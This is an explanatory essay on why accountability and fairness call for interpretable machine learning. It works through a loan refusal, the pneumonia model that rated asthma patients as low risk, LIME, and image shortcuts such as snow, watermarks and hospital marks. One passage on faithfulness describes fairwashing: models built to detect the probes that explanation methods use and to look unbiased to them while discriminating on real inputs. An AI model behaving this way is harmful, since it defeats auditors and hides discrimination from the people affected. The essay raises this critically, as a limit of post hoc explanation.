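# Why accountability and fairness call for interpretable machine learning: the questions of evidence and bias

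## What accountability and fairness ask of a model's prediction

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how people can understand the predictions of machine learning models. A machine learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray image, into a prediction. Its rule for doing so is not written by a programmer but fitted by an algorithm to training data, a large collection of past examples whose right answers, called labels, are already recorded. Some of these rules fit on a page, but those of neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of arithmetic, are too long. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Anyone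 with access to the network can print out all of those numbers, but reading them would not explain why a picture got its label.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its predictions. An explanation tells a person why a model made a particular prediction or how it behaves in general. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* lists scientific discovery, the repair of faulty models, accountability, legal rights and the detection of bias as reasons people want explanations. In public policy, explanation and fairness usually appear together. Of 28 published sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also address fairness, according to *Beyond XAI* (2023).

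### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model predicts that she will not repay it. She can reasonably ask what evidence supports the prediction and whether bias in the training data has affected it. The evidence might be three missed payments last year, which she would probably accept as a reason, or her postcode, which she might not. The training data might contain few people like her, or might record how badly banks treated them in the past.

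The bank's easiest reply is that the model is accurate. Before putting a model to work, developers test it on labelled examples held back from training and count how often it is right. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes, this score is calculated from only the predictions and the labels. It does not depend on how the model got from the application to the prediction, so two models can earn the same score while relying on different parts of the application. The score is also an average over thousands of borrowers, so it does not show whether the model had good grounds for its prediction in her case.

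A high score can give false reassurance about the training data, because the held-back examples come from the same records and have the same gaps. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the applicants it turned away in the past have no label and may be missing from the data altogether. The records can also mismeasure repayment. Some repayment histories count only loans from formal banks, while immigrant communities, at least historically, did more of their lending informally, so the records understate how reliably their members repay. If those borrowers make up a small part of the data, the model's mistakes about them will barely change its overall score.

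### Accountability, fairness and the word "bias"

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions. *Follow the Norm* (2026) uses a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Whoever acts owes an account of what they did, and why it was right, to a forum entitled to question and judge them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds that the forum must be able to impose sanctions. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, include a duty to repair harm and rule out "the algorithm did it" as an excuse. Together, these requirements mean that somebody at the bank must give reasons for refusing the loan, and must answer for the decision and correct it if it was wrong. Reasons matter partly because they help to locate the fault. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that without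 them it is unclear whether a failure came from the design, biased training data or misuse.

Fairness requires that decisions not put people at an unjustified disadvantage, above all because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids basing certain decisions. Researchers have proposed several competing measures of fairness, discussed below with the COMPAS risk score. Mitchell and colleagues caution that any such measure has a social goal built into it.

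"Bias" is a harder word because writers use it for at least three things. It can mean unrepresentative data, such as the missing applicants and the uncounted informal loans. Mitchell and colleagues call both statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is. It can also mean a systematic shift in decisions, as when a model rates one group's chance of repaying a few points too low, whatever the cause. Newspapers tend to mean something close to this, a model that performs unjustifiably worse for a disadvantaged group. And it can mean unjust treatment, which is possible even with perfectly accurate data. If past discrimination kept a group in badly paid work and its members really do default more often as a result, an accurate model will refuse more of them without any statistical error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper,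 makes the same distinction between samples that misrepresent the population and representative data that reflect earlier discrimination.

"Training-data bias" covers both data that misrepresent people and data that accurately record past unfair treatment. Collecting more data may help with the first by filling the gap that the missing applicants left, but it will do nothing about the second. A flaw in the data also doesn't always affect the decision. If the missing applicants would have repaid at the same rate as similar people who got loans, their absence may change very little. With either kind of bias, somebody still has to find out whether it made a difference to the applicant.

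### The argument for interpretability

The case for interpretability that runs through this literature has roughly four steps.

1. A decision that seriously affects someone calls for reasons and for a way to correct mistakes.
2. Nobody can fully write down, as a score to test a model against, what makes such a decision fair and well founded.
3. People must therefore look at how the model reaches its predictions and judge for themselves.
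4. Explanations of the model allow them to do so.

The claim about reasons is the least controversial, though it has limits. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that explanations take time and effort, and that society tends to demand them only when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. A loan refusal meets the first two conditions, but the applicant may have no grounds to suspect an error until she has seen the reasons for the refusal.

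The claim about scores comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* calls the problem incompleteness and distinguishes it from uncertainty. A developer can calculate how unsure a model is when data is scarce, but may be unable to state everything that fairness rules out in a loan model, and some biases come to light only afterwards. In the paper's example, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, turned out to contain gender stereotypes that nobody had put there on purpose. Lipton describes a similar mismatch in hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but cannot directly optimize the last two.

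People can disagree about how much of accountability and fairness remains to be formalized. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that many systems need no explanation, either because their errors have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that they work. They also concede that researchers on fairness and privacy turned their criteria into mathematics and made progress without interpretability. But a formal criterion covers only the kind of unfairness it defines, and in lending or hiring it would be rash to assume that every kind has been defined.

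The step from there to looking inside the model is weaker than it first appears. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) sets out five routes to accountability: openness about data and code, models that people can read, inspection of a finished model, measurement of its performance, and properties that designers guarantee in advance. Measurement and guarantees don't require anyone to understand the model. A designer can, for instance, build a credit model in which a higher income never lowers the score. An outcome audit, which tests for bias by comparing decisions across groups or matched cases, may pick up many small disparities in lending that a person reading explanations would miss. But an auditor usually has to choose the groups beforehand, and the result will not show why a disparity arose. It also cannot settle who was wronged in a particular case,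 as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note. So the argument for interpretability looks stronger for answering the applicant's question about evidence than for discovering bias against a group.

A middle course is to resubmit her application with only her race changed and see whether the decision changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a different decision would be enough of an explanation for the law, without any need to look inside the model. But many models never receive race as an input, and they can still reconstruct it from a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn in the same report that shopping patterns can reveal age, gender and social status. Testing for proxies requires a record of the attribute that the bank left out.

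The most contested claim is that explanations provide what accountability and fairness require. Part of the difficulty is that the goal is vague. Lipton found that papers used "interpretability" in several senses without defining it. Some used it for models whose whole calculation a person could step through, others for models in which each part has an intuitive meaning, and others for post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training for a model that people cannot understand directly. An argument for interpretability in a more demanding sense does not automatically justify a method that supplies only post hoc explanations.

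Post hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the model's prediction. Many such methods work by feeding a model slightly altered inputs and recording its outputs. Researchers have built models that detect these artificial inputs and produce unbiased-looking outputs for them while discriminating on real ones, an example of what critics call fairwashing. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) notes that regulators justify the notices lenders must send to refused applicants as a protection against discrimination, even though explanation methods are unreliable indicators of it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats fairwashing as a risk inherent in all post hoc explanation, whether or not the developer is dishonest. Deliberate attacks alone are thin support for so strong a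 claim, but explanations can also mislead by accident. Kim and Doshi-Velez report that several methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights. People had not noticed, partly because the highlighted regions were the ones they expected to see.

Even a faithful explanation may not help the applicant. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a list of influential features does not show whether the reasoning was defensible by any standard. Lipton thought that contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong, requires an explanation whose claims can be shown to be false and a way to change the decision when they are. In recourse, by contrast, the applicant accepts the rule and changes something about herself to get a better result next time.

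### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds of method recur in the cases that follow. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes methods of each kind.

- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction, perhaps a large one for missed payments and a small one for income. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods, and for images the scores form a heat map known as a saliency map.
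- A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the decision, for example that the applicant would have received the loan with an income 3,000 euros higher. It need not reveal the model's inner workings, so a bank can give one without publishing its model.
- A concept-based explanation reports how far a prediction depends on something people have a word for, such as a colour or a person's gender, even where no single input stands for it. Methods of this kind look for the concept in the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output.
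- Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. For the refused applicant, it would pick out the past borrowers whose records did most to bring about the refusal.
- An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a system that adds up points. It needs no separate explanation, because the model serves as its own.

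Feature attributions and counterfactuals mainly help answer the question about evidence, and training-data attribution helps answer the one about data. Inherently interpretable models avoid the worry about faithfulness, which is one reason *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends interpretability for high-stakes decisions. Researchers disagree about whether these models are less accurate. Kim and Doshi-Velez think that a readable model can often predict well, but that neural networks are much more accurate in image recognition. Lipton pointed out that even a decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network if it has thousands of branches.

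### How the demand became a research programme

Explanation is an old concern in artificial intelligence. Early systems worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, although users often found the trace unhelpful. Today's demand for explanation took shape in 2014, when a White House review warned that decisions made with big data could discriminate without anyone intending it, and expressed alarm at an "impenetrable set of algorithms". On 12 December, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's abstract called for classifiers that people could easily interpret and for practical ways to test existing ones for compliance with a policy. The workshop became an annual event, and by February 2018 the subject had its own conference, now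 called FAccT.

The law made the need for explanations more urgent. In June 2016 Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, claimed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018, would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They presented this to computer scientists as an opportunity. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) replied that the regulation contained no such legally binding right, and proposed counterfactuals as useful information that companies could provide anyway. The example below of a refused phone contract shows what the law does require.

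DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded explainable AI for a different purpose. It called for proposals in 2016 and launched a four-year programme in May 2017, with 11 teams developing methods and another studying the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended users as people such as intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles, who need to know when to trust a system. The programme did not aim at fairness to the people affected by a decision, though many of the same techniques serve both purposes.

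Visualization researchers also published a growing number of papers on interactive tools for inspecting neural networks, as *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018) recorded. By early 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had counted more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability from the previous five years. Scrutiny of the methods took longer. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviewed several popular approaches in which technical flaws had since been found, and called for researchers to study how those flaws had escaped notice.

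## A pneumonia risk model that rated asthma patients as low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s, funded by the Cost-Effective HealthCare programme, that compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer.

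Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results.

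The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports their explanation that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This early treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the pattern might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

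The team decided against using the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to deal with the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. But they had found the problem only because a different model happened to be readable, and they assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and possibly others like it. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, the network might have rated them as low risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it by hand.

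### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a method intended to make that sacrifice of accuracy unnecessary. A generalized additive model (GAM) works out a separate score for each feature and adds the scores together. Their version, called a GA2M, also has terms for some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

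Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g turns it into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which it makes sense to add scores. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a function of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of two features together. Logistic regression is the special case where every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms. In a GAM each fⱼ can take any shape, so the risk score for age can stay flat until 50 and climb steeply after 66. The training algorithm fits the single-feature terms first, then looks for pairs that would reduce the remaining errors. On the pneumonia data it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

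Each single-feature term is a graph of the score against the feature, and each two-feature term is a heat map. These pictures are the model itself, so redrawing a graph changes the predictions.

Suppose an 86-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia, fast breathing and a history of asthma. In the table below, the baseline (equivalent to a 10% risk) and the score for age come from Caruana and colleagues. The other scores are invented, and all her remaining terms are zero.

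| Term | As trained | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fast breathing | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Asthma | −0.60 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total (log-odds) | −2.047 | −1.447 | −1.147 |
| Risk of death | 11.4% | 19.0% | 24.1% |

The last row follows from p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 15%, it sends her home under the original model and admits her under either edited version. A doctor who saw only the 11.4% would have little reason to object. On the asthma graph, however, patients with asthma score lower than patients without it. A doctor would notice that this is the wrong way round and could delete or redraw the term. Because the algorithm centres every term to average zero across the training patients, deleting one does not raise or lower predictions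 overall.

The dataset contains 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Random forests and LogitBoost, the two black boxes in the comparison, each combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test set |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
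| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

They did not train a new neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them near 0.86. So the GA2M seems to have given up little or no accuracy here.

Its graphs also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had thought to check its effect.

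The graph does not show why asthma patients died less often, so the doctors had to supply the explanation. The size of the correction is also a matter of judgement. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editing tool called GAM Changer and used it with a physician to edit the same pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero and called this conservative, since asthma might well raise the risk. They also removed a drop in predicted risk after the age of 100, and the tool showed that this edit mostly affected women. Accuracy on past patients can't show whether such edits are right, because the asthma patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A safer model may therefore score slightly worse on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot stop someone from editing a bias into a model.

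### A true pattern as a harmful reason

The hospital records accurately showed deaths after treatment, but the decision to admit someone depends on their risk without it. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the training data was biased in the sense that treated patients stood in for patients who had not yet been treated. This bias made asthma a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for the prediction. Medical image classifiers have also relied on shortcuts.

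Whether asthma counts as good evidence depends on how the prediction is used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model that includes the asthma effect, because the insurer's patients will keep receiving that care. The same model would be dangerous if used to decide whom to admit.

Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. The 46 features also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could recover some of the pattern from them, much as a lending model can reconstruct race from proxies. Caruana therefore recommends keeping variables such as asthma, race and gender in a readable model and editing out their effects after training.

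If the hospital had used the unedited model, deaths among the asthma patients it sent home might eventually have exposed the error. With some harmful models, even the deaths would not reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they do not get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy goes up.

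It's less clear that finding the asthma pattern required a readable model. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had learned it, but they could also have tested the network by changing "asthma" from no to yes in patients' records and checking how the prediction changed. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tried an automated version of this test on models trained on stroke patients. They planted flaws in 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a risk factor, and gave the language model GPT-6 Astra access only to the models' predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script found all 24, though it was written with those kinds of flaw in mind and given a list of known risk factors.

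These results weaken the argument that a hospital must be able to read a model to catch a reversed risk factor, but reading the model is still useful. The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the irregularity was real but too small to count. Somebody would have to sort through the reports and would still need a way to repair the model.

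### Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) draws a stronger conclusion from such cases. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should build a model people can understand from the start, rather than explain a black box afterwards.

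Part of Rudin's argument is that post hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the black box. Many approximate it with a simpler model, and Rudin says this model must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the black box if the approximation were perfect. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of them. This is a good objection to approximations, but it doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. A counterfactual can be exactly true of a model without reproducing the rest of it. Rudin instead objects that the smallest change on paper that would reverse a decision may not be the easiest one for a particular applicant, and that the bank may know things that are not in its database.

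Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as blood pressure or number of previous loans. One example is a list of three short rules that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. People who can read a model also notice mistakes in the data and fix them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

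Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder alternative would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies profit from keeping models secret.

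### The dispute over accuracy

Most comparisons on tabular data support a slightly weaker claim than Rudin's, that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. On Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression, a GA2M, boosted trees and a neural network all scored between 0.789 and 0.794.

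The best evidence on the other side comes from a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rates the models with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess, in which a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten out of eleven comparisons. The benchmark included the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used form of GA2M, but the best results came from systems that combine several different models and are much harder to interpret.

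But Elo counts wins and ignores their size. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that on 24 real datasets, LightGBM, a black box made of boosted trees, had an average AUC of 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080. With differences that small, a model could win most comparisons and still be barely more accurate.

Newer black boxes may be widening the gap. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on many tables before they are used on a new one. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes one that ranks fourth among 109 entries on TabArena's current leaderboard. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM beat XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, but the best black boxes still outperformed the interpretable models.

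Additive models may lose less accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new GA2M on 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then removed whole regions from the training data and tested the models on those regions. Across 22 datasets, their GA2M lost less accuracy on average than LightGBM, and it did better by this measure on 18 of them. This advantage would not have helped with asthma, because the experiment assumed that the relation between features and outcome stays the same, and sending asthma patients home would have changed it.

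One drawback of interpretable models may be their size. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, the EBM needed an average of 2,278 fitted pieces on the real datasets. Across a larger set of 40 datasets, models with 14 to 28 times fewer pieces than the strong performers had AUCs 0.006 to 0.014 lower. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, adds that the heat maps for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. A doctor can still look up one graph in a large model, such as the one for asthma, but reading the whole model is harder.

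For a decision like the one about pneumonia, losing a few thousandths of AUC seems reasonable if it lets people find and remove a dangerous pattern. But Rudin's stricter rule would be awkward to enforce, because a company could escape it by showing a tiny advantage in accuracy. The milder proposal would at least make the company report the size of that advantage.

### Hybrid models and unequal access to reasons

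Developers can also compromise with a hybrid interpretable model, which uses short rules for some cases and passes the rest to a black box. In one model that predicts reoffending, a rule covers people aged 30 or over with no previous crimes, two more rules cover other combinations of age and criminal record, and a random forest handles everybody else. If a smaller share of a group fits the rules, its members will get readable decisions less often.

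In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this difference. If the rules decide 80% of cases in one group and 50% in another, the disparity is 0.3. They used four methods to train thousands of hybrids on data about criminal defendants, income and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. In some cases the disparity came close to 1, meaning one group almost always got a readable decision and another almost never did. The disparity was generally largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method, African-American defendants generally received readable decisions less often than other defendants.

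Jabbar Zare and colleagues could shrink the gap by capping it at 0.05 during training, with little effect on accuracy, but the cap did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Hybrids with almost the same accuracy often assigned different people to the rules and to the black box, so whether a defendant got a readable decision could depend on which hybrid the developer happened to pick.

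## Image classifiers that relied on snow, watermarks and hospital tags

Doctors could find the asthma pattern because the pneumonia model had a term for asthma. An image classifier has no such terms, since its input is a grid of pixels and no single pixel has a meaning a doctor could check. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore mostly post hoc, and much of the confidence in these explanations comes from a few cases where a heat map exposed a shortcut.

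### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known of these cases, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression whose inputs came from an early layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on other pictures. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

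Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts had most influenced the predictions, and answered again.

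| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped, but the test was easy. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, and the ten photographs included both of the mistakes that reveal the classifier's reliance on it. The test also had no good classifier for comparison, so the drop in trust might partly be a general reaction to seeing explanations.

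### How LIME works

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the same paper introduced. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one, but only for inputs close to the one being explained. It works with any model because it only needs to submit inputs and record the outputs.

For a picture x, the explanation is the simple model g that minimizes

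ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to be explained, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues let g be a weighted sum with at most K terms, and measured the mismatch as

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over altered copies z of the picture. D is the distance between a copy and the original, σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original remain in the copy.

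1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels.
2. Make altered copies by greying out patches at random.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Select the K most useful patches and fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs.
6. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights.

Suppose a picture of a husky in snow has only two patches, the snow and the animal. Let D² be the number of patches greyed out and σ² be 1.44, so that each greyed-out patch halves a copy's weight. The outputs in this table are invented.

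| Copy | Model's probability of "wolf" | Weight | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing greyed out | 0.80 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Animal greyed out | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Snow greyed out | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Both greyed out | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The best fit is g = 0.15 + 0.62 × snow + 0.02 × animal. Removing the snow lowers the output by 0.65 if the animal is visible and by 0.56 if it isn't. The weight for snow is the average of these two drops, counting the first twice because its copies are closer to the original, which gives (2 × 0.65 + 0.56) / 3 = 0.62. The remaining mismatch L is only 0.0009, so g approximates the model well here, and LIME would highlight the snow.

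Real pictures have many more patches and need thousands of copies. Explaining one prediction by Inception took about ten minutes in 2016. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce a somewhat different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also pointed out that greying out patches cannot explain some predictions, such as a model's labelling of sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

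LIME also exposed a shortcut in a text classifier that nobody had planted. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and was 94% accurate on held-back posts. The explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in posts about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another version after removing many of these words. It scored 88.6% on the held-back posts and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who looked only at the test score would have chosen the worse classifier, but most crowd workers who compared explanations of the two picked the better one.

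### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognized some horses by a tag naming the photograph's source. The classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique older than today's neural networks, and had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognized horses in the test pictures with excellent accuracy, but for some of them the heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses. Nobody had noticed this, since people rarely look through thousands of training pictures one by one.

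The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output, such as its score for "horse", and passes it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit in a layer divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to it. If a unit with relevance 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below it, those units get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. Each step preserves the total, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score. Unlike LIME, the method requires access to the model's internals, but it does not depend on randomly altered copies of the image.

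Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the heat maps by changing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the classifier much less confident, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its classification from "car" to "horse". They repeated the cutting test with a neural network fine-tuned on the same flawed collection. This network relied on the horse and rider instead, and its output hardly changed.

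They call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. To find more of them without reading every heat map, they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It computes heat maps for all the pictures in a category, shrinks them to the same size, groups similar ones together and shows the groups to a person. For horses it found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

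SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly by this padding, and different padding strongly changed its output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand and missed the shortcut.

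### Chest X-rays and hospital marks

A medical model that relies on an irrelevant cue, as the horse classifier relied on a watermark, could miss a disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. This difference is so large that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test data.

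A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on the combined test data. Its scores were lower within each hospital, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, because identifying the hospital doesn't help to rank patients who all come from the same one. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But most regions of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital with near certainty, so covering the token would probably not have removed the shortcut.

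The most convincing evidence came from an experiment that used no explanations. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on their own test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on their own data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on the hospitals' own data, but this gain did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

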